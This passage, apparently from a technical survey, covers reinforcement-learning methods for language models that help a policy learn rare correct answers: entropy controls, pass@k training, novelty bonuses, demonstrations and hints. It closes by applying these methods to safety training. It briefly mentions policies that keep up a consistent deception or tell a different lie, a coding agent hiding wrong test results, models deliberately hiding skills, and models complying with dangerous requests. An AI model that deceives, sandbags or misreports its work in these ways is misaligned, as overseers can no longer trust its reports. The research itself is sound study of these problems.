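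Cui and colleagues instead limit updates from the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Their Clip-Cov method drops the gradient from a small random sample of high-covariance tokens, while KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to the tokens with the highest covariance. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running these methods in the verl training software, lists the results. For Qwen2.5-32B, the average over seven mathematics benchmarks was 45.8% with GRPO, 47.2% with looser clipping, 50.3% with Clip-Cov and 52.2% with KL-Cov. The 7-billion-parameter model gained only about two points from the best method.

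Jin and colleagues' comparison is less favourable. The trainer made four updates per batch, except in the two rows marked otherwise. The mathematics columns average five benchmarks, and the last column averages one programming and one instruction-following benchmark.

| Method | Final entropy | Mathematics, average accuracy | Mathematics, pass@64 | Other tasks, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (untrained) | not given | 20.4% | 68.4% | 55.3% |
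| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.12 | 44.1% | 74.4% | 53.2% |
| GRPO | 0.02 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 52.5% |
| Looser upper clipping | 0.54 | 44.0% | 73.8% | 49.3% |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.31 | 45.4% | 73.8% | 51.1% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.21 | 45.0% | 75.8% | 51.8% |
| KL-Cov | 0.20 | 43.5% | 74.4% | 51.6% |

All four remedies raised pass@64 in mathematics above that of GRPO with four updates per batch. But GRPO with one update per batch did about as well as most of them, so much of their benefit may come from undoing damage caused by reusing each batch. None of them preserved the base model's pass@64 on the other tasks. The adaptive bonus also lowered average accuracy in programming from GRPO's 12.4% to 6.3%. Random tokens may be especially harmful in programs, where a single wrong token can make the whole answer fail.

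*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, recommends Clip-Cov over entropy bonuses and looser clipping, but warns that it only slows some collapses. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% to 0.2% on MATH500 between steps 3,600 and 4,000. Its answers ran to the length limit, and almost none contained a final answer in the required format. Most updates around that time had no reward differences to learn from and no tokens for Clip-Cov to restrict. Clip-Cov works by adjusting the gradient, so it can't restart learning when the gradient is zero.

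### Best-of-*n* selection

In best-of-*n* selection, the trainer draws *n* answers, scores them and keeps the best. Its success rate is therefore the policy's pass@*n*. If good answers have a small probability *p*, a 50% chance of success requires

$$n\approx\frac{0.69}{p}$$

For a 50% chance of drawing an answer of probability *p* at least once, a model needs about 69 samples when *p* is one in a hundred and 693,000 when *p* is one in a million. Selecting one answer from *n* samples can make any answer at most *n* times as likely, because the selected answer must be among those samples. Selection can therefore make rare answers more common, but an answer with probability zero stays at zero.

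Repeating the process can overcome this limit only if the policy samples a good answer to imitate. Suppose a trainer selects the best of eight answers, trains the policy to imitate the selected answers exactly, and starts again. A good answer with a probability of one in a million would become about eight times as likely in each early round and reach 88% after seven rounds. In practice, the first round needs about a million samples before the selected answers are likely to include a good one. With fewer, the policy usually has only bad answers to imitate, so good answers don't become more likely.

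Selecting varied answers can reduce the number that need grading. Tuyls and colleagues used a protein model to generate 2,048 sequences for each prompt, then chose which ones to check by how much they differed from those already chosen. They needed 6.7 checks on average to find a plausible protein, compared with 240 when choosing at random, though they judged plausibility with structure-prediction software instead of laboratory tests. This method would help where people have to grade the answers, but the pool must still contain a good answer, so the model still has to generate on the order of 1/*p* samples.

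### Training on pass@k

Pass@k training rewards a set of *k* answers if at least one is correct, whereas ordinary training rewards each answer separately. A second correct answer adds nothing to the set's reward, so there is less incentive to repeat a solution and more to try different ones.

Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, derive the advantage that this objective gives to individual answers when all members of a set share its reward. Apart from an overall factor of *k*, which is the same for every prompt, they are

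$$A_{\text{correct}}=(1-p)^k,\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=-p(1-p)^{k-1}$$

Without dividing by the standard deviation, ordinary training gives correct answers an advantage of 1 − *p* and incorrect answers −*p*. With *k* = 8 and *p* = 1%, a correct answer gets 0.92 under pass@k training and 0.99 under ordinary training. At *p* = 50%, it gets 0.004 instead of 0.5. Pass@k training therefore mostly switches off learning on prompts that the policy already solves. Hard prompts get a larger share of the update, but a prompt with no correct rollouts still gets no signal.

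How the trainer estimates the objective also matters. With the common estimator by Walder and Karkhanis, if one of eight rollouts is correct, each wrong answer gets (*k* − 1)/7 as much credit as the correct one. That share is zero for *k* = 1, three-sevenths for *k* = 4, and one for *k* = 8, where all answers get equal credit and the group becomes uniform. This can remove the learning signal on the prompts where a correct answer is hardest to find.

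### Bonuses for novel answers

A novelty bonus rewards an answer for being different from the others. Tuyls and colleagues measure the difference with the model's own internal activations. They average the activations of the last layer over an answer's tokens to get a list of numbers *h*, and set the reward for answer *i* to

$$r_i+\beta\,h_i^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h_i,\qquad \Sigma=\lambda I+\sum_j h_jh_j^{\top}$$

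Here β is the strength of the bonus, λ is a small constant and the sum covers the rollouts in the same group. Suppose seven of eight rollouts have the same *h*, and the eighth has an *h* perpendicular to it. If all eight vectors have length 1 and λ is close to zero, the first seven rollouts each get a bonus of about β/7 and the eighth gets about β. The rewards therefore differ even when all eight answers are wrong, so GRPO can still update the policy.

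After training with this bonus, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached the same success rate on the 2024 AIME with 80 samples as it did with 256 samples after ordinary GRPO. The bonus kept pass@k at large *k* about as high as the base model's, or higher, on the three benchmarks Tuyls and colleagues tested. On MATH, the answers of the model trained with the bonus were less likely under the base model than the GRPO model's answers were, which suggests that it did more than repeat the base model's most likely answers.

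They also added a similar bonus directly to the logits while the untrained model was writing. On the 200 hardest MATH questions that the model could solve, this version solved fewer than ordinary sampling at first and overtook it only after 512 to 640 samples per question. Novel directions were mostly worse than familiar ones, so they helped only when there were enough samples to exhaust the familiar ones.

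These methods work only as well as their measure of novelty. When Tuyls and colleagues used a novelty bonus to select answers from a pool, it helped strong models most and could make the weakest ones do worse. When every answer in a group is wrong, the bonus rewards those that differ from the rest, whether or not they are closer to being right.

Orney and colleagues' method, Poly-EPO, scores sets of answers on both correctness and variety. A second language model sorts the answers by reasoning strategy, and each set's score is its average reward times the number of different strategies, divided by the number of answers in the set. A set of one correct and one wrong answer scores 1/4 if both use the same strategy and 1/2 if they use different ones. A wrong answer can thus receive credit for using a different strategy from a correct one in its set, but if every answer is wrong, every set scores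 zero.

Orney and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 53,000 mathematics problems and report pass@k gains of up to 20% with Poly-EPO. Models trained with GRPO, with or without a separate novelty bonus, had lower pass@k than the base model from about 32 samples. Only the separate bonus can provide a training signal when every sampled answer is wrong, yet Poly-EPO did better on the test problems. Poly-EPO's advantage must therefore come from prompts where the policy succeeded at least once, and from transfer to other prompts.

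For much of the run, both methods that rewarded variety also found at least one correct answer on more training prompts than plain GRPO did. This is some evidence that encouraging variety on solvable prompts can make correct answers to other prompts easier to find.

### Trials on problems unsolved in 128 attempts

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested several of these remedies on much harder problems before proposing a method that gives the policy the start of a worked solution. They collected competition problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts of up to 32,768 tokens each, then trained the model with GRPO, using eight rollouts per problem.

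An entropy bonus combined with a KL penalty solved no more problems than ordinary GRPO, and entropy grew out of control early in training. This is expected given the form of the bonus, because when nearly every group fails, the reward does almost nothing to counteract the bonus.

Looser clipping also didn't help the policy solve more problems, and it made entropy explode. Qu and colleagues suggest that a few large updates on a rare success can't teach the policy the whole solution, but do raise the probability of some of the solution's tokens, such as "Wait" and "maybe", which many continuations can follow. The policy would then become less certain about its usual answers without learning the new one. The researchers' results varied a lot with the clipping limit. They list an upper setting of 5.0 for most of their experiments, compared with DAPO's 0.28, so moderate settings may not fail in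 the same way.

Increasing *k* in pass@k training lowered both the average reward and the number of problems solved. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the estimator, which gives wrong answers more of the credit on problems where correct ones are already scarce.

The trials did not include a novelty bonus or a higher temperature. Qu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which lowers the probability of the less likely of two options from 1% to about 0.3%.

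Ordinary GRPO training on the same problems raised average accuracy from 0.57% to 13.6% and pass@16 from 7.4% to 32.9%. The untrained model scored above zero because a problem it failed 128 times could still have a success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. At an average rate of 0.57%, about 4.5% of groups of eight answers would contain a success, or roughly 11 groups in each pass through 256 problems. Successes may have been rarer during training because answers had a shorter limit of 16,384 tokens.

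The experiment therefore tests the remedies on rare answers rather than missing ones. Entropy bonuses, looser clipping and pass@k training didn't make rare answers easier to learn than ordinary GRPO did. The experiment also shows that a policy can learn to solve many problems it failed to solve in its first 128 attempts.

### Easy problems and ray interference

Qu and colleagues also mixed in easier problems, hoping the policy would learn skills it could use on the hard ones. The untrained model solved the easy problems about 30% of the time.

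| Training problems | Hard problems, average accuracy | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| 256 hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% |
| 256 hard and about 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% |

The easy problems improved performance on the AIME but slowed learning on the hard set. Qu and colleagues attribute this to *ray interference*, in which training favours tasks that already bring rewards, and those updates slow progress on the others. The imbalance comes from the softmax gradient, which in the two-answer model pushes the correct answer's logit about 37 times as hard on a problem with a 30% success rate as on one with a 0.57% success rate. When both problems depend on the same weights, the easy one largely determines how those weights change.

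Part of the slowdown may simply come from having fewer rollouts on the hard problems. If all the runs had the same number of steps, adding 1,000 easy problems would leave only about a fifth of the rollouts for the hard ones. But fewer rollouts should only slow learning, and Qu and colleagues report that performance on the hard set levelled off in the mixed run while it was still improving in the run with only hard problems.

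The paper also reports training on a single hard problem together with a single easy one. An unrelated easy problem greatly delayed learning on the hard one. For a related easy problem, the main text describes a slight speed-up compared with training on the hard problem alone, but a figure caption describes a large delay. Even without this contradiction, one pair of problems could not settle whether related easy problems help.

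In Prakash and Buvanesh's experiment, by contrast, small graphs helped the policy learn to solve large ones. The policy was learning nothing from the large graphs alone, so the small ones could not slow its learning. The small graphs that helped also shared a search method with the large ones, whereas Qu and colleagues chose their easy problems by success rate. In safety training, unrelated easy prompts could likewise take up most of the update without helping with the hard ones.

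### Keeping rare answers and finding missing ones

The remedies worked best when the policy already had successes to learn from. Cui and colleagues trained only on groups that contained both a success and a failure. The main risk is that training strengthens the most common solution until the others disappear. Limiting how much each update changes high-covariance tokens, or rewarding sets that contain several strategies, reduces this risk.

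On Qu and colleagues' problems, the main delay comes before the first success. Looser clipping and pass@k training only change how strongly a success counts after the policy has sampled it. An entropy bonus changes what the policy samples, but it spreads probability over so many bad continuations that a long correct answer may become even less likely. Higher temperature and novelty bonuses can act before the first success, so they are better candidates for finding missing answers. However, they can work only if the missing answer is a few unlikely choices away, or differs from the common ones in a way the novelty measure detects.

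By this standard, some honest answers should be much easier to reach than others. Admitting a mistake may take only one unusual sentence, which random sampling could produce. Replacing a consistent deception could take many changes that have to agree with one another, and the policy could earn a novelty bonus by telling a different lie.

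## Attempts that supply demonstrations or hints

Instead of waiting for the policy to sample a good answer, a trainer who already has one can train the policy to imitate it, or put part of it in the prompt and train the policy only on what it writes next. Both approaches have taught models to solve problems they almost never solved before. Imitation teaches rare answers faster, but a few hundred badly matched demonstrations can leave a policy worse than before training. Hints avoid that damage, but they work only if what the policy learns from hinted prompts carries over to prompts without hints.

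### Imitation before reinforcement learning

As the two-answer model showed, supervised fine-tuning doesn't slow down when the policy rarely samples the target. Developers of reasoning models therefore often begin with a *warm start* of imitation, then switch to reinforcement learning once the policy succeeds often enough to learn from its own answers.

*Cell-o1* (2025) describes training a model to label batches of biological cells. Without a warm start, reinforcement learning stalled because the model made so many formatting errors and wrong assignments that its rewards stayed at zero or below. After fine-tuning on worked examples, the model produced enough valid answers for reinforcement learning to improve it. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise calls imitation essential when a policy can't produce enough successes by itself, but warns that imitation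 may generalise less well than reinforcement learning.

The choice of demonstrations matters. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on complete human-written solutions to their hard problems. The model then succeeded in 2.0% of attempts at those problems, compared with 13.6% after reinforcement learning alone. It scored 33.9% on the 2025 AIME, down from the original model's 48.1%. The human solutions were written in a very different style from the model's own long, self-correcting answers. After many passes, the policy had memorised the solutions and its answers had lost most of their variety. If training was stopped early, the policy couldn't write reliably in either style.

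Fine-tuning on demonstrations can cause problems even when they match the model's style. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on their own correct answers, one for each of 1,000 hard problems. Entropy fell sharply, reaching as low as 0.01 during the reinforcement learning that followed, and pass@64 began to fall after about 100 steps. They expect that a much larger set of answers would prevent this, but it would take more resources to collect.

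The timing of supervised fine-tuning also matters. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models taken from early in fine-tuning make better starting points than fully fine-tuned ones. In an experiment on mathematics problems, *Beyond Two-Stage Training* (2025) found that a warm start helped most at the beginning of reinforcement learning and less as training went on. Training on the supervised and reinforcement learning objectives at once, with equal weight, did worse than reinforcement learning alone.

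### The importance-weight problem

A trainer can also put another model's answers directly into the policy gradient. The standard way to do this without bias is an *importance weight*, the policy's probability of the answer divided by the source's probability of it. If μ is the source, then

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_y \mu(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\,r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

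The two μs cancel, leaving the exact policy gradient, as long as the source can produce every rewarded answer that the policy can.

Exact weights don't speed up training when the policy gives the good answer a low probability. Suppose the source always writes the good answer and the policy writes it once in a million times. The weight is then one in a million, and the push on the good answer's logit is very nearly the same. The good answer now appears in every batch, so training no longer depends on the luck of sampling it. But in the two-answer model the policy still needs about 500,000 units of time to reach 50%, as it does with the exact gradient.

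Dropping the weight removes the delay, because the update becomes the supervised fine-tuning gradient multiplied by the advantage. But the policy then learns to imitate the source, with all the risks of imitation, and the update no longer follows the gradient of the expected reward.

Exact weighting is unusable for long answers. If the policy gives each token of a 1,000-token demonstration a probability of 90%, its probability for the whole answer is about 10⁻⁴⁶. Weights can also become huge when the policy often produces something the source rarely produces, which makes the updates very noisy. Researchers usually weight each token separately instead, which introduces bias but keeps the weights within a usable range.

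### One demonstration among eight rollouts

Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, introduce LUFFY, which adds demonstrations to GRPO. Each group contains seven answers from the policy and one correct answer from DeepSeek-R1. If all seven rollouts fail, the group still has unequal rewards because the demonstration is correct. The demonstration's advantage is 0.875 and each failure's is −0.125, since LUFFY doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If all seven succeed, every advantage is zero and the demonstration has no effect, so its influence fades as the policy improves.

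LUFFY sets the source's probability to 1 for every token, partly because the source and the policy may split text into tokens differently. Each token's weight is then π, the policy's probability of that token. Yan and colleagues found that training with this weight mainly reinforced the parts of a demonstration that were already likely under the policy. Entropy collapsed faster than in ordinary on-policy training, and scores rose quickly at first, then levelled off at about the on-policy result.

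They fix this by replacing the weight π with π/(π + 0.1). The table shows how strongly each version raises the logit of a demonstrated token when the advantage is 1.

| Policy's probability of the token | Plain weight | LUFFY's reshaped weight | Imitation (no weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 1.00 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.010 | 0.082 | 0.99 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.090 | 0.225 | 0.90 |
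| 1 in 2 | 0.250 | 0.069 | 0.50 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.090 | 0.009 | 0.10 |

LUFFY's reshaping shifts emphasis from likely tokens to fairly unlikely ones, but it can strengthen a token's gradient by at most a factor of ten. A token to which the policy gives a one-in-a-million probability still gets only about a hundred-thousandth of the gradient that imitation would give it. LUFFY should therefore work best when a demonstration consists of steps the policy occasionally takes, and much less well when it depends on a step the policy practically never takes.

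On-policy training of Llama-3.1-8B worked on an easier set of problems, but its reward fell to zero on a harder set. LUFFY's reward rose steadily on both, which is direct evidence that outside answers can get training started when the policy's own answers can't. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LUFFY averaged 50.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.5% for on-policy training and 48.2% for imitation followed by reinforcement learning.

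### Two software bugs and a reversed ranking

The last of those comparisons didn't hold up. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) reported two bugs in widely used fine-tuning software. The more serious one affected DeepSpeed when it kept the optimiser in CPU memory instead of on the GPU. DeepSpeed splits each batch into smaller pieces to save memory, and the bug discarded the gradients from all but the first piece. The other bug weighted answers of different lengths incorrectly. LUFFY runs on other software, so the DeepSpeed bug weakened only the imitation baselines.

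| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Yan and colleagues | Limozin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy reinforcement learning only | 45.5% | not tested |
| Imitation only | 44.1% | 52.2% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 48.2% | 57.0% |
| LUFFY | 50.1% | 46.3% |

With the bugs fixed, imitation alone did better than LUFFY. Limozin and colleagues ran their LUFFY reproduction only once, but even LUFFY's originally reported score is well below 57.0%. The two-stage recipe with 50 steps of reinforcement learning instead of 500 reached 55.6%, using a little over half as much computation as LUFFY.

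The gap was far wider on Llama-3.1-8B, which was pretrained on less mathematics. Imitation followed by reinforcement learning averaged 43.7% on five benchmarks, while LUFFY averaged 14.4%. After imitation, the policy began reinforcement learning with a training reward of about 60%, a level LUFFY never came close to. Limozin and colleagues attribute LUFFY's poor result to the seven policy rollouts in each group, which carry almost no signal early on and dilute the demonstration. The weights in the earlier table may be another cause, because they weaken the demonstration most at the tokens to which a weak policy assigns the lowest probability.

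These results support using outside answers but weaken the case for mixing them into a policy gradient. The apparent conflict with Qu and colleagues' poor results with imitation may come from differences in data and models. Limozin and colleagues had about 46,000 long solutions, written by a reasoning model, and a base model that could learn a lot from them, whereas Qu and colleagues had human solutions to 256 problems and a model that already reasoned well. Limozin and colleagues tested only two models, trained them only on mathematics, and didn't try LUFFY on a policy that had already had a proper warm start.

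### POPE

Qu and colleagues' own method, Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE), uses human solutions without imitating them.

1. Collect problems that the base model fails in all 128 attempts, and find a human-written solution to each.
2. Cut the solution at several evenly spaced points. Have the model continue from each cut, and keep the shortest opening that leads to at least one success. If none does, use a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.
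3. Put this opening in the prompt as a hint, with an instruction to study it and complete the solution.
4. Train with GRPO on equal numbers of hinted and plain versions of the problems, and score only what the policy writes itself.

The hint is part of the prompt, so the update never directly makes the hint's words more likely. This avoids the importance-weight problem, and the policy doesn't have to copy another style.

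The next table gives the scores after training with hints. The brackets show the gain, in percentage points, over training on the same problems without hints. The policy saw no hints during testing.

| Training problems | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 15.5% (+2.0) | 42.5% (+9.6) | 53.1% (+3.5) | 37.8% (+6.8) |
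| 256 hard and 256 easy | 14.3% (+6.1) | 38.9% (+15.1) | 58.8% (+1.6) | 38.1% (+0.9) |
| 256 hard and about 1,000 easy | 14.0% (+11.7) | 36.4% (+11.3) | 62.0% (+0.1) | 40.5% (+3.4) |

POPE raised the base model's AIME score from 48% to 58%, but the hints contributed little to that gain, since training on the same mixture of hard and easy problems without them reached 57.2%. The hints helped much more on the hard problems, where they largely prevented the easy problems from interfering with learning. They also helped on HMMT, a harder competition, especially in pass@16, which rose from 60.1% to 70.4% in the largest mixture.

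The model could probably already solve most of the hard problems on rare occasions, so POPE mainly shows that hints help a model learn such problems faster and learn more of them. Qu and colleagues expect hints to be insufficient when a model lacks the knowledge a problem requires.

### Why hinted practice helps without the hint

A hinted prompt and a plain prompt are different inputs, so POPE depends entirely on transfer between them through shared weights. It is designed to create the situation in the earlier example of two dangerous prompts, where training on the easier prompt helped the policy learn on the harder one.

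Qu and colleagues attribute the transfer to reasoning models' tendency to check their work and return to earlier steps. While continuing from a hint, a model may restate the hint's idea or derive it again. Some of its own tokens then cover the part of the solution that the hint supplied, and training can reinforce those tokens. When given the problem without the hint, the policy only needs to reach a point from which it has learned to finish.

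To test this, they changed the instruction to tell the model to use the hint silently and not to repeat, paraphrase or refer to any part of it. If restating the hint helps learning carry over, this change should hurt performance on problems without hints. With the new instruction, the policy solved more problems when it had a hint but had a lower pass@32 when it didn't. On one problem they examined closely, the answers produced without the hint had also stopped using most of its ideas.

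The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The altered instruction also made the hinted task easier and changed the kind of answer the policy produced in training, and either could have reduced the transfer. The experiment does show that a policy can get better at following hints while learning less about solving tasks without them.

### Other sources of hints

Four other methods get their hints from elsewhere. PrefixRL (Setlur and colleagues) uses the opening of a correct answer that the base model wrote. In SAGE, from *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the policy reads a reference solution and writes its own hint. *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the first steps of answers from much weaker models. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement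 Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein, 2026) uses problem-solving advice that doesn't depend on the problem.

| Method | Source of the hint | Main extra cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Human solution | One solution per problem | Pass@16 of 42.5% on hard problems, against 32.9% without hints |
| PrefixRL | Base model's own correct answer | Sampling until the first success | Same training reward as the best alternative for half the computation |
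| SAGE | Policy's summary of a reference solution | One solution per problem, extra rollouts | Average scores 1.2 to 2.0 points above GRPO |
| Weak-model prefixes | Models with 1 or 2 billion parameters | One cheap run of the small model | Pass@128 of 70.7%, against 67.8% for GRPO |
| General instructions | Five fixed sentences of advice | Choosing the advice, an extra calculation per update | 5% relative gain on a small model, none on a larger one |

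The results come from different models and test sets, so the last column doesn't rank the methods.

### Reusing a rare success

PrefixRL needs a checker and a lot of sampling, but no outside solutions. Setlur and colleagues chose 1,000 problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B, trained to reason at length, had failed 512 times. They kept sampling until they had one correct answer to each problem, which takes 1/*p* attempts on average for a problem with success rate *p*. They cut each answer at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length, used the three opening sections as hints, and trained on the problem with each hint and without one.

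The earlier example of a 20-token answer shows why this helps. The policy gets each token right half the time, so it completes the answer about once in a million attempts. Given the first 19 tokens, it succeeds half the time. Once it has learned the last token, it can start from the first 18, and so on back to the beginning. One known success therefore makes every step learnable with a reward only for the final answer. Setlur and colleagues prove that, on some problems, PrefixRL can learn in this backward order with a number of samples that grows polynomially with the length of the answer, while the standard method needs exponentially many.

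In the bound for PrefixRL, the number of updates grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts it took to find the success. Going from a thousand attempts to a million roughly doubles the number of updates, but the initial search still takes a thousand times as much compute. PrefixRL therefore makes good use of a rare success but does little to reduce the compute needed to find one. The proof also assumes that the model can represent a policy that reproduces the correct answers exactly.

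Even counting the initial search, PrefixRL needed about half the computation of a warm start followed by reinforcement learning to reach the same training reward. Its final accuracy on the training problems without hints was 45 percentage points higher for the Llama model and 30 points higher for Qwen3-4B. On the 2025 AIME, the Llama model's pass@1 rose from 38.2% to 61.3%. Hints from Qwen worked about as well for Llama as Llama's own, so a trainer could take hints from another model's rare successes.

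Setlur and colleagues also trained on hinted problems alone, and performance on the same problems without hints still improved, though more slowly when the hints covered most of the solution. The policy did not simply copy the hints. On one problem, about 90% of its hinted answers at first used the Erdős–Gallai theorem, which many of the hints mentioned. That share fell steadily, while a different theorem, at first used in fewer than 2% of answers, became more common. Its answers to the problem without hints changed in the same way.

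Another test added a different problem and its full solution to the prompt. When the two problems shared a strategy, training raised pass@4 to 63% on the training problem and 60% on the one in the prompt. Ordinary training on the training problem alone reached only 18%. Adding an unrelated problem to the prompt did not produce this gain. Learning also carried over between tasks that shared a method in the graph and puzzle experiments.

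### Hints of the right strength

SAGE gives a hint only when every answer in a group has failed. The current policy reads the reference solution and writes a short plan as the hint. The trainer makes the hints more detailed until a group contains a success or the hints reach the maximum level. Despite the name "self-hint", the information comes from the reference solution, which DeepSeek-R1 wrote in these experiments.

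Liao and colleagues also calculate how strong a hint should be. With success probability *p* and group size *G*, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G$$

The probability that a group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures is 99.2% when the success rate *p* is 1/2, but only 7.7% when *p* is 1% or 99%. A hint that reveals the answer therefore leaves GRPO with as little to learn from as a problem the policy almost never solves. The right hint strength changes as the policy improves, which may be why hints from the current policy worked better than fixed hints or hints from a stronger model.

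The update must also calculate each answer's probability with the hint still in the prompt. Leaving the hint out of the update makes the answers off-policy, and it made training markedly less stable.

### Bad hints and general advice

Prefixes written by weak models show that a hint can help even when it isn't correct. A language model judged most of these prefixes to be unhelpful or misleading. Adding them to a fifth of the training prompts still raised Qwen2.5-7B's pass@128 from 67.8% to 70.7%, though pass@1 rose only from 38.3% to 39.0%. Better prefixes from models in the same family as the policy helped less, presumably because they were too similar to what the policy would have written itself.

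An unfamiliar opening probably disrupts the policy's usual patterns and keeps its answers varied. But the untrained model's pass@128 was 72.1%, so the method only reduced the drop that training usually causes. It resembles a novelty bonus more than POPE. The gain almost disappeared when half the prompts contained a prefix, which suggests that the method is sensitive to its settings or that some of the differences are noise.

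Dilkes and colleagues' instructions contain no solutions either. One is to consider what symmetry a problem has and how it could reduce the number of cases. In each group of eight rollouts, five get one instruction each and three get none. Besides making the usual update, the trainer trains the policy to give the correct answers without the instruction. This step is imitation, so the method doesn't rely only on transfer through shared weights. The filter for correct answers was essential, since training on all the answers ended 12.9% below ordinary reinforcement learning.

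Average accuracy for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 24.4% to 25.6% over five runs. For Qwen3-4B it fell from 36.1% to 34.5% over three runs, a drop small enough to be chance. Dilkes and colleagues found a possible explanation for the contrast by sampling the untrained models with and without the instructions. The instructions raised pass@256 from 51.2% to 54.4% for the smaller model and lowered it from 63.3% to 55.8% for the larger one. Researchers can make this comparison before training to see whether an instruction brings out answers that plain prompts miss.

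### Whether hinted training is still on-policy

Zhao and colleagues classify training by who wrote the training answers. Hinted training is on-policy under this classification, because the policy writes every token that the update scores. It is less clearly on-policy with respect to the plain prompt, because the policy would almost never have written the hint and its continuation unaided.

Zhao and colleagues' survey separates two conditions for a good answer: the policy has to reach a useful partial answer, and it has to choose good next tokens from there. A hint brings the policy to the partial answer, and reinforcement learning then improves its choice of next tokens. To reach such points without a hint, the policy has to transfer what it learned with one.

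The first premise of the argument for a hard limit still holds, because updates act only on what the policy samples. The third premise fails, because training on hinted prompts makes rare answers more likely even on prompts without hints. In POPE and SAGE, however, the guidance comes from a solution the policy did not write. PrefixRL can work without such a solution, but its checker must still identify a successful attempt when the policy eventually produces one. These methods show that a short opening can be enough for the policy to write the rest, but none shows a policy correcting itself without outside judgement.

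### What a hint towards aligned conduct could be

All these experiments use mathematics, where a solution has a natural first half. For a dangerous request, the obvious counterpart, the opening of a refusal such as "I can't help with that", would probably be a poor hint. The policy would then refuse in almost every rollout, and a group with eight successes gives GRPO no learning signal. Worse, the decision to refuse lies in the words the hint supplies, which the update doesn't train. A model solving a maths problem can go back and rederive an earlier step, but one that has already begun to refuse has no reason to reconsider whether to refuse. By Qu and colleagues' explanation, little should therefore carry over to the plain prompt.

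The hint may work better in the reasoning before the answer. The prompt could supply a first thought about who might use the information and what could go wrong, then leave the policy to decide whether to answer. The policy would then refuse in some rollouts and comply in others, so the update would act on that decision. The trainer could shorten the thought as the policy improved.

A general instruction could also serve as the hint. In 2021, Askell and others gave a model a prompt that made it better aligned, then trained it to behave the same way without the prompt. They called this *context distillation*, and Dilkes and colleagues trace their approach to it. Suppose a policy refuses a dangerous request once in a million times by default, but 30% of the time when a system prompt asks it to consider possible harm. With that prompt, about 94% of groups of eight responses would contain both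 refusals and compliance. The trainer could reinforce the refusals and also train the policy to imitate them without the system prompt, so it would no longer matter that they are rare there. As with the password-locked models, this works only if some prompt brings out the behaviour, which the trainer could check by sampling with and without the prompt.

Hints may be unnecessary for refusals, though, since people can easily write good examples to imitate. They make more sense where a trainer can recognise good conduct but can't easily write it in the model's own style, such as when a coding agent should admit during a long task that its earlier test results were wrong. The trainer could search many attempts for one honest admission, as PrefixRL does for one correct answer, and have the policy continue from just before it. The reward would still have to distinguish a full admission from a partial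 one that hides the worst error.

The altered-instruction experiment suggests that the main risk is a policy becoming more reliable with a hint but less reliable without it. In mathematics, that only wastes training. In safety training, it would produce a model that behaves well when its prompt mentions harm but behaves as before when it doesn't, so the trainer would have to measure success on requests without the hint.

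## Safety training when nearly every answer is unsafe

Most of the evidence so far comes from mathematics, puzzles and deliberately hidden skills. Safety training is a more direct test because it tries to correct a real fault, models helping with dangerous requests they should refuse. Uniform groups are common in this training, and supplying safe answers makes it more effective. But the tested models already refused fairly often before training, and on-policy reinforcement learning alone made most of them safer.

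### Groups with no safe answer

In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first ran plain GRPO on Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models, using harmful prompts and a reward based only on whether the answer was safe. In half of the groups of eight answers, every answer was unsafe, so all the advantages were zero.

Liao and colleagues chose the strength of a hint using a formula that, applied to safety training, gives the probability that a group of *G* answers contains both safe and unsafe ones. This probability is 1 − *p*^*G* − (1 − *p*)^*G*, where *p* is the chance of a safe answer. The term *p*^*G* is the probability that every answer is safe and there is nothing to correct. The missing signal does harm when every answer is unsafe, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)^*G*.

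A group of eight unsafe answers is weak evidence that safe ones are extremely rare. The 95% upper confidence bound on the policy's rate of safe answers to that prompt is 31%. If every prompt had the same 8.3% chance of a safe answer, half of the groups would be entirely unsafe.

In a later run with Qwen3-8B, about 24% of answers to harmful prompts were safe. If that rate held for every prompt, only 11% of groups would contain no safe answer. The two figures come from different runs, but the gap suggests that the policy usually refuses some requests and almost never refuses others.

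### Why the unsafe answers became more varied

Chen and colleagues found that, on the hardest prompts, the share of unsafe answers stayed high while those answers became more varied in meaning. They call this *unsafe diversification* and attribute it to the entropy bonus in their training objective.

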